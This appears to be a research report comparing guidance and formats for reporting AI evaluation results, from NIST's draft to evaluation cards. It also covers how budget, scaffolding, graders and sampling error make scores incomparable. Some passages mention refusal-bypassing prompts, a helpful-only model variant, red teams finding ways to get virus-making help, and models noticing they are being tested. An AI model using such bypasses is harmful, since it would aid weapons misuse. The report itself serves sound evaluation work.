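Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by a group of researchers, discusses the draft's reporting practices one by one. NIST advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details of the evaluation and consider publishing results for individual questions alongside overall scores. NIST describes releasing transcripts, the full records of a model's work, as an emerging practice. It also advises evaluators to qualify their claims, which Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises as not generalising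 beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

NIST treats variation between runs and the choice of questions as separate sources of uncertainty. Reporting both would make SecureBio's narrow margin for GPT-5.5 easier to interpret.

The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both score 70% on a test of 100 questions. Alder's model always misses the same 30 questions, while Birch's has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. With three independent attempts at each question, Alder's model would still solve 70, but Birch's would solve about 97. The average score doesn't show this difference, which could matter a lot to someone assessing misuse.

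NIST has also drafted fill-in templates, one for datasets and one for models, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It plans to submit them as the basis for an international standard. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters, leaving out components such as output filters, because they consider documentation of whole systems less mature. This seriously limits the templates' use for evaluation reports, since harnesses and filters can change a score considerably.

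A newer draft concerns uplift studies, which STREAM's first version leaves out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.)

### The international network and the Canadian institute

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its best-practice document of July 2026 builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for most of the detail on agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

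The network wants evaluators to report the purpose of a test, the uncertainty in its results, the model's reasoning effort setting and any remarks by the model that suggest it knew it was being tested. It also wants them to document the number of attempts, how they combined the results, whether safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model. The host matters because the same model can perform worse on another company's servers, for example if that company has compressed it to save memory. For several of these items, though, the network doesn't specify whether evaluators should publish what they document.

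The network also recommends using separate questions for tuning prompts and for the final score, so that evaluators don't choose a prompt that happens to suit the questions they report. It suggests using only 20–30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point, but this can make the score much less precise on a small test. For a single run with a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 points with 120 questions and about ±18 with only 30 of them. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

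AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some principles that the members had already agreed on. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and present the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand. Members considered templates useful, but participants in the discussions disagreed on how flexible templates should be. NIST (2026) notes that this consensus reflects much of its own work, including the AI 800-2 draft. The similarities between the government documents are therefore only weak evidence that several institutes reached the same view independently.

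The Canadian institute's post, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, starts from a presumption of maximum transparency. It says evaluators should explain what a test is for and what kind of user it represents, and disclose their relationship with the developer. If a model marks the answers, they should identify its version and give its prompt. The institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers, much as the Frontier Model Forum does. But it expects evaluators to justify withholding information, whereas the forum expects them to be confident that sharing it is safe.

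### Agreements and conflicts

The table compares the six sets of guidance: the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, OpenAI's playbook, AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it, NIST AI 800-2, the international network's document and the Canadian post.

| Item | Who asks for it | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, at least in outline | All six | The Frontier Model Forum reserves detailed methods and elicitation for trusted networks, except on public benchmarks |
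| Results | All six | NIST suggests adding results for individual questions; SecureBio gives only overall scores |
| Limits of the evidence | All six | SecureBio concentrates on limits to its access |
| Purpose of the test | All except SecureBio | OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim |
| Statistical uncertainty | NIST, the network and the Canadian institute | The Frontier Model Forum mentions only statistical power, as a possible limitation |
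| Full budget, including tokens, time and cost | OpenAI | The network covers attempts and reasoning effort |
| Funding or conflicts of interest | SecureBio and the Canadian institute | SecureBio also discloses when it received no funding |
| Test questions | No common rule | The Frontier Model Forum wants a safe example; SecureBio and the Canadian institute keep some or most questions private |

The conflict over methods arises partly from treating elicitation as a single item. In Alder's long entry on LabRescue, the 16,000-token limit and the single attempt per question would hardly help an attacker, but a prompt that bypassed the model's refusals might help a great deal, and the Canadian institute would also keep it from the public. A template could therefore have public fields for the budget and tools, and a separate field for an attestation about sensitive prompts.

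Test questions are a harder problem because there are two reasons to keep them secret. If a question could help somebody make a weapon, it is usually safe to show it to Alder, and the Frontier Model Forum allows developers to receive private test sets. But if the worry is that Alder will train its model on the question, Alder shouldn't see it. The Canadian institute suggests that impartial outside bodies keep such questions. Publishing transcripts, as NIST suggests, would reveal the questions, so this mainly suits public benchmarks and questions that evaluators no longer need. Alder may not know enough about a private test's questions or marking to describe them in its model report, in which case the outside evaluator would have to describe them.

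## Evaluation cards and machine-readable records

Researchers have designed three formats for reporting evaluations that have confusingly similar names but do quite different jobs.

| | Audit Cards (April 2025) | EvalCards (November 2025) | Evaluation Cards (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The circumstances of an evaluation | One model's scores | Published scores from many sources |
| Who fills it in | The evaluator | The developer | Software |
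| Contents | Open questions on six topics | A row for each test | 28 fields and four warning signals |
| Tried on | 20 reports | 3 models | About 102,000 results |

Evaluation Cards depend on machine-readable records, which let people search and compare results in ways that a written report doesn't allow.

### Audit Cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that even a technically sound evaluation can mislead readers who don't know how it came about. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation by an organisation, including a developer's tests of its own model. The evaluator reports on six topics:

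- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they tested, for what purpose, and which later changes would make the results obsolete;
- how they tested it, and how to interpret the scores;
- their access to the model and their time, staff and computing budget;
- how the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest or confidentiality agreements;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

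Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The checklist consists of open questions, such as "Was the evaluation timeline sufficient for comprehensive testing?", so some answers can be much more detailed than others. Developers can put the answers in a system card instead of a separate document.

Staufer and colleagues chose the topics by scoring 25 papers on how strongly each recommended reporting 24 details, then grouping the details with expert advice. They also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Some said that people currently judge evaluators mostly informally, by reputation and earlier work.

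Staufer and colleagues then graded 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, pay and conflicts of interest. No report explained what would make its results obsolete.

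The score of 0.15 may look worse than it is, because 13 of the 20 documents were developers' own papers and model cards, where readers can usually assume that the evaluators were employees. But the seven reports from outside evaluators, for which this information matters most, all scored zero. Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance documents, and only two required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources.

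### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format meant to be "easy to write, easy to understand, and hard to miss". The developer first lists the languages and the kinds of input and output it tested. Each test then gets one row with five entries: the ability, the benchmark, the metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot") and the score with any other style of prompting. Safety tests have a table with the same columns, and the developer can add footnotes. The card should appear wherever people get the model, such as its download page.

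Dhar and colleagues based the card's design on a survey of research on evaluation reporting. They concluded that reports often omit details needed to repeat a test, scatter information across several documents and give regulators too little to assess risks. They have not tested the card with users.

They filled in cards for three models, including OLMo 2, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Even for OLMo 2, they often had to search other papers and benchmark websites to find out which metric a score used. Six of the nine capability rows have no zero-shot score, although that column is meant to let readers compare models on a common basis. The only safety score is an average over six datasets, so readers can't tell whether the model does badly on a particular risk.

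The format is too small for most dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI could enter Astra's 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench in a single row, but it would have to put the experts' baseline, the number of attempts and the second score, which counts refusals as correct, in the footnotes.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues thought that the work of filling in forms had held back earlier formats, so they built software that assembles the cards from existing data. The software takes test results from the shared database that Batzner and colleagues described, and details of the models from public catalogues. Another tool uses a language model to write descriptions of benchmarks from papers and data repositories.

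To choose the fields, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorted them into five stages, from designing an evaluation to publishing it. They made fields only for information that usually appears in published documents, so they left out items such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing. The resulting 28 fields include a benchmark's purpose, scoring and known limitations.

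The software then computes four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of the output. Tests of agents also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
- **Completeness:** the share of the 28 fields that have a value.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.
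- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model, test and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range.

For example, the cards show that three organisations reported GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics test. Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain summary, which describes a missing setting in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees generally liked the cards, but Reuel and colleagues recruited them through their own networks and have not yet run a systematic usability study.

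### The gaps in published results

By June 2026 the cards covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that:

- 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the settings in the reproducibility signal;
- the median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%;
- 98.2% of combinations of a model and a benchmark had scores from only one party;
- in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of its range.

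The first two figures are weaker evidence of poor reporting than they seem, because temperature and output length are optional in the database and many records come from leaderboards. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a tool that converts results from several popular leaderboards. If a developer gave the temperature in its paper but the leaderboard showed only the score, the converted record could lack the temperature.

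In a comparison of 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, against 16.6% for outsiders. A figure of exactly zero could come partly from how the database collected developers' scores. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That may be true, but those sources don't include everything developers publish.

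A completeness score of 10.7% is equivalent to three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written description, which supplies many of the fields. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The median could therefore rise sharply if the tool described more benchmarks, even if nobody published new information about them.

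On the other hand, the reproducibility signal is lenient. A result can pass without giving the prompt, so some of the 3.5% that passed may be impossible to repeat. On the project's website, the share with an undisclosed setting is now 78% of 134,652 results. Reuel and colleagues may have added better-documented sources or changed the definition, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean reporting has improved.

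The disagreement in 94 of 181 cases is more informative because it comes from the scores themselves. Some of it may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold does not adjust for test size.

### One result as a record

HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests, reported a score for OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The record in the format of Batzner and colleagues has these fields, among others, with some names simplified here:

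- `model`: openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20
- `evaluator`: crfm (the Stanford centre behind HELM)
- `evaluator_relationship`: third_party
- `software`: helm, version unknown
- `benchmark`: MMLU-Pro
- `metric`: COT correct
- `lower_is_better`: false
- `score`: 0.713, on a scale from 0 to 1
- `temperature`: no value
- `max_tokens`: no value

("COT" stands for chain of thought, which means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.)

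A system card could give all of this in two sentences, but somebody would have to read them and copy out the details before comparing the score with others. With records, a short query can do this for thousands of results. Suppose a database contains four companies' scores on the same 100 virology questions:

| Company | `metric` | `max_tokens` | `score` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | accuracy | 16,000 | 0.52 |
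| Birch | pass@10 | 16,000 | 0.61 |
| Cedar | accuracy | No value | 0.66 |
| Dogwood | pass@1 | 16,000 | 0.58 |

A reader who wants only scores with the same scoring method could run this query:

```
SELECT company, score FROM results
WHERE benchmark = 'Virology-100' AND metric = 'accuracy'
```

It returns Alder and Cedar. It correctly leaves out Birch, whose metric, "pass@10", stands for its ten attempts at each question.

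Machine-readable records can also preserve decimal places that a writer would round off. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, the accuracy scores on GAIA, a test of AI assistants, include 0.03846 for Grok 2 and 0.11538 in another row. These are 1/26 and 3/26, which suggests that the test had 26 questions and that the scores differ by only two correct answers.

### Missing values and mismatched names

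The virology query also wrongly leaves out Dogwood. "Pass@1" means that the model had one attempt at each question, so on this test it is the same as accuracy. Adding the condition `max_tokens = 16000` excludes Cedar too, although it may well have used that limit. Neither omission triggers a warning.

In the real database, 95.6% of results had no value for the maximum output length, so a query for any particular limit would miss nearly all of them. None of the results for agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. A reader who accepts records with blanks may get results from very different conditions.

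Software can match some names automatically. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind and found that their software correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, it would match all three names correctly only about 66% of the time. Accuracy may be higher for common names, but it could be lower on new data, because Reuel and colleagues developed the matching rules on the same database they used for this check.

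Merging too many names causes problems, as does merging too few. For MMLU-Pro, the cards flag a large disagreement over "Llama 3.2", with 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Conversely, Reuel and colleagues keep HELM's "COT correct" separate from ordinary accuracy because the prompting matters, but a query for "accuracy" will then miss it.

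### Private tests and open-ended exercises

Alder could add its score on LabRescue, its own biology test, to the database without revealing the questions. But nobody else could run the test, so the database would have no independent score to compare with Alder's. If Alder later replaced half the questions and kept the name, a query would return the old and new scores as results on the same test.

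The database has an optional field for a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters a file, which could help a little. Alder could publish the checksum of its file of questions and answers and show the file itself to a government institute. The institute could then confirm that this was the file behind the published score.

Red teaming and other open-ended exercises are harder to record because the format requires a number for every result. Suppose experts spend three weeks attacking the safeguards on Birch's model and find two ways to get help with making a virus. Birch could record "successful attacks: 2" and mark lower numbers as better. Cedar's testers might find none because they stopped after an afternoon, and Cedar's model would then rank above Birch's. Answers to the questions in an Audit Card would show the difference in time and expertise, but a person would have to read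 both sets to notice it.

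## Why the same field can hold results that cannot be compared

A score field usually holds one number, which depends on the versions of the test and model, how much help the model had, who marked the answers and which people took the test for comparison. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. A virology test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used in the spring of 2025 illustrates this.

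### One virology test, two answer formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, asks models to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In the single-answer format, the model picks one correct option from a list. In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, it has to identify every correct option. Reed and colleagues, in their audit of model reports, compared the scores of two OpenAI models in both formats:

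| Model | Single answer, run by OpenAI | Multiple response, run by SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

o3 seems no better than the older o1 in OpenAI's figures, but it is nine points ahead in SecureBio's. o3's score also differs by 15 points between the two formats. If one company reported 59% in the easier format and another reported 44% in the harder one, their models could be equally good.

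The multiple-response format lowers scores so much because a model must judge every option correctly to get a question right. Suppose every question has five options. A model that guesses is right 20% of the time in the single-answer format, but only about 3% of the time in the multiple-response format, where there are 32 ways to accept or reject the five options. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right in 0.85^5, or 44%, of questions. With 81% accuracy per option, it gets all five right in only 35%, so a four-point difference in accuracy per option becomes a nine-point difference in the score.

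Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. This is plausible, although 59% would be a low ceiling unless many of the remaining questions were flawed or far harder than the rest. The two columns also differ in more than format. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI had released its report.

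OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* states that the models answered SecureBio's virology questions in the single-answer format. Four months later, the text on these questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) didn't mention the format. Both cards report 350 questions and an average human score of 40%, so a reader might reasonably assume that the format was the same, but can't confirm it from that text.

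Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three chemical and biological tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But as Reed and colleagues note in their caption, Gemini's virology score came from the easier format of the test, while the available expert scores came from the harder one. Since o3 scored 15 points lower in the harder format, a mismatch like this could make a model that only equals the experts look well ahead of them, even if both scores are accurate.

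### Which version of the model

A model's name can refer to several versions. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ran the virology test on the later of two checkpoints, or versions saved before the launch. OpenAI notes that these differ slightly from the released model. Such a difference may hardly affect a virology score, but refusal training can affect it greatly.

For o3, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests. On long written questions about creating biological threats, this version scored above 20% at each of the five stages, from idea to release. The versions OpenAI planned to launch refused every question about operational planning. Either version's score could be entered in a field labelled "o3 score", although the helpful-only score is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who gets around the safeguards, and the launch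 version's score is more relevant to ordinary use.

For models that anyone can download, scores also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a test of several such models in which every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. In one case, an intermediary service failed to pass on the reasoning effort setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels. A tester could have entered "high" in a template's reasoning effort field in good faith, even though the model never received that setting.

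### Tools and scaffolding

Web access raised the score of the launch version of o3 by 7% on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit biological knowledge, but did not change the score of the smaller o4-mini. Allowing web access can therefore change the gap between two models' scores as well as the scores themselves.

On tests of agents, the scaffolding often matters more. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether different scaffolds rank models the same way. On a reliability scale that runs up to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a test of web browsing to 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research. The lower figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58, but it suggests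 that on some tests the choice of scaffold largely determines which model comes first.

Even the computer an agent works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changing only the limits on memory and processing power. The score was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of standard data tools, and under tight limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any solution code. Few system cards have a place to report these limits.

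### How much a larger budget changes the score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the best recent measurement of these effects. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. They ran each model ten times on every task and gave it 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, usually far more than testers allow. The models could submit new answers up to 999 times. Half the runs gave feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the other half only confirmed that the software had saved it.

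| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
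| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The usual budget was already large for two of the upper limits, those on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. Readers therefore can't correct for a small budget by adding a standard number of points, since the right correction depends on both the test and the model. Gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems.

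McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether they were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The larger figure is more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, than for biology, where a novice has several plausible explanations for a failed experiment and no quick way to check them.

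The token budget can have a very large effect on measured hacking ability. AISI expresses this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Two testers using those budgets could both complete the field correctly and publish horizons that differ sixfold for the same model.

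A shared budget that is too small doesn't fully solve this. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit can hide much of their lead over older ones. AISI found that the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range, and publishing the whole curve of performance against budget.

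### Attempts and what counts as success

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks under two rules:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 whether the models had one attempt or five. But if one report gave only GPT-5.4's five-attempt score and another gave only GPT-5.5's one-attempt score, the older model would seem to be ahead, with 71.4% against 66.7%.

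OpenAI's own hacking tests in the same card follow three other rules. For professional-level challenges, OpenAI reports success within 12 attempts, based on 16 runs. For weaknesses in web applications, it averages three runs to measure how consistently the model succeeds. For simulated networks, the model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so one success counts as much as 16. Each rule may suit its test, but the resulting percentages are not directly comparable.

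Scores can differ widely even when the total token budget is the same. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same number of tokens in total. When they counted a question as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

### Graders and human baselines

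Two equally good models can get different scores because their answers are marked differently. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly. One company's marker also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, so its model scores 60%. The other company's marker rejects 20% of the right answers, so its model scores 40%. Real markers are probably seldom this bad, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of marking model can have a sizeable effect. Revising the marking scheme could also change the scores, even if the marking model stays the same. OpenAI made such a revision for its long biology questions after comparing its automated marker with a biosecurity expert.

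The choice of baseline also makes results hard to compare. For an open-answer test on repairing laboratory procedures, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI also gives a "consensus" expert score of 54%. Only the helpful-only version of o3 with web access reached the median, and no o3 or o4-mini version reached the consensus score. On the test of tacit knowledge, nearly all the models beat the 80th percentile of experts, at 63%, but no o3 or o4-mini version beat the consensus score of 80%. If two companies' models had the same score, one company could report that its model exceeds expert performance and the other that its model falls short, only because they picked different baselines.

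### Sampling error

Two scores can differ by chance even when all the settings match. A test contains only some of the questions the tester could have asked, and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the score is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

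Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. For a score of 60% on a test of that size, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/33) = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±17 points, so it runs from 43% to 77%. For the difference between two models, the margin is wider still, because both scores are uncertain:

| Questions | Standard error at 60% | 95% interval | Gap between two models needed to rule out chance |
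|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.5 points | ±17 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | ±10 points | 14 points |
| 322 | 2.7 points | ±5 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | ±3 points | 4 points |

Many of the differences readers notice between reports are smaller than this. For example, Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies, scored 52% and 61% on 100 virology questions. Even if they had tested under identical conditions, the nine-point gap could be due to chance. AISI's results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a test of just 21 tasks, in which case their five-attempt scores would be 15 and 19 successes. AISI says GPT-5.5's lead over other models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks is within the margin of error.

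The virology example is also less clear-cut under this formula. With 350 questions, OpenAI's tie between o1 and o3 has a margin of about ±7 points. If SecureBio used the 322 questions of its later GPT-5.5 test, its nine-point gap has a margin of about ±8. Both results are therefore compatible with o3 being, say, five points better than o1 in both formats. The drop in each model's score, 15 points for o3 and 24 for o1, is much too large to be chance.

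These margins assume that the two models' results are independent. When both models answer the same questions, a reader with question-by-question results can often calculate a narrower margin. Suppose Birch's model gets 12 questions right that Alder's gets wrong, Alder's gets three right that Birch's gets wrong, and they agree on the other 85. The gap is still nine points, but its margin shrinks to about ±7 points, so it is probably real. If the models disagree on 51 questions, split 30 to 21, the same gap has a margin of ±14 points. A reader who has only the two overall percentages can't tell which case applies.

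The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats every question as independent. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, has three questions on each procedure, and a model that misunderstands the procedure may miss all three. The formula does cover chance variation between runs when the tester runs each question once. This variation can be large on small agent tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a run on 15 tasks scored 73% and an exact repeat scored 87%. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points on the same 15 tasks, so part of that effect may be noise.

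Adding questions to a test reduces sampling error but does not correct for differences in answer format or budget. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about leads of less than three points on agent tests until the configurations are documented and matched.

Scores are not always this fragile. Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, were close to those from its own runs. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on the test's hardest set of 198 questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. But multiple-choice tests without tools have far fewer settings to vary than tests that use open answers, private questions or agents, as dangerous capability evaluations increasingly do.

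### The settings a template must fix

A template that only asks for the number of attempts makes disclosures comparable. To make the results comparable, it has to set the number itself, and the same applies to at least these settings:

| Setting | What the template must fix |
|---|---|
| Test | The exact questions, the answer format and the scoring rule |
| Model | Whether refusal training and filters are on, and how refusals count |
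| Tools | The scaffold, web access and the size of the machine |
| Budget | The reasoning effort and the token limits, preferably at several levels |
| Attempts | How many, whether the mean or any success counts, and whether the model learns if it was right |
| Grader | The same people or model version, with the same instructions |
| Baseline | One set of human scores from the same questions and format, with the same statistic, such as the median |

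The template should also require the exact model version and host, the number of questions and runs, and a confidence interval calculated by the same method in every report. The values can differ between companies, but without them a reader can't tell which model a score belongs to or whether a gap between scores could be due to chance.

A good objection to standardising all of this is that the best setup for comparing models can be the wrong one for finding the most that a single model can do, as OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators recognises. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore lets prompts and settings vary with the goal but recommends the same scoring in every case.

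A template could therefore have two score fields, one for a standard run with every setting fixed and one for the developer's best effort, with the settings described. Birch's 61%, from ten attempts with web search and no refusal training, would go in the best-effort field. To fill in the standard field, Birch would have to rerun the test under the same conditions as Alder. The best-effort score usually matters more for a safety decision, because an attacker won't keep to the standard settings, but only the standard scores would support a claim that one model is more capable than the other.

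## What audits of published reports found

Fixed settings would help readers only if developers reported them, and developers have often left out even simpler details, such as a sample question. Several groups have measured these gaps, each grading many companies' documents against a single list of fields. They mostly checked whether a company had disclosed an item, so their findings are good evidence about whether companies disclosed the same items but only indirect evidence about whether their results can be compared.

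### Three reports against STREAM

The most detailed audit of dangerous capability reporting is from October 2025. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the chemical and biological benchmarks in three model reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3 (April), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). These were among the most detailed reports at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about these tests to grade, so the whole industry would probably have scored lower.

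All three reports came out before STREAM, which dates from August 2025, so the audit provides a baseline for later reports but no evidence of whether STREAM has any effect. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat audit of 2026 reports. Higher marks in a repeat wouldn't be enough to show that STREAM had an effect, because Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

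Usually, two of the three researchers graded a test separately before all three settled the marks together. Only one researcher did the initial grading of the Gemini report because time was short. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but weren't independent of the standard.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so the results count 23. For each of the 23, Reed and colleagues recorded the best mark that any test in the three reports earned.

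| Best mark in any report | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 8 |
| Partly met | 8 |
| Not met | 7 |

A report that followed the best available practice on every criterion would score only 12 out of 23, or about 52%. It would get 8 points for criteria fully met and 4 for criteria partly met, which count for half a point each.

The real reports did worse, because no single test had all the best practices:

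| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on repairing laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long written questions about biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Highest for any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest for any test | 5 of 19 |

The totals vary because some criteria don't apply to every test. Both o3 figures come from the same OpenAI document. The long written questions are more sensitive, which could explain part of the gap, but some of it may be inconsistent writing. For example, OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open answers.

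All three companies used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but they reported different details about it. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score but no labelled confidence intervals, so readers could not compare either item across all three reports. Each company could have filled its own gap by reporting what a competitor had reported. This would have made the disclosures more comparable, though the scores would still have come from different answer formats.

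The seven criteria that no report met include a sample question, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most when a test is private. Anthropic described its 33 bioweapons questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps towards making one. Readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or how detailed its answers had to be. Reed and colleagues think a company could publish one question, with the dangerous parts removed, with little risk of spoiling the test.

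They suspect that companies keep elicitation details back partly because the details are commercially valuable. On the third gap, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating, although Anthropic had published a threshold for each test and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra publishes some of its indicative thresholds, so reporting has improved in at least this respect.

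### A hundred indicators for 13 companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader list, with 100 indicators on subjects from training data and energy use to whistleblower protection. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what counts and an example of a satisfactory answer, which makes the list a fairly strict template.

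Seven companies filled in the form for their flagship models: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers used public documents to fill it in for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts in.

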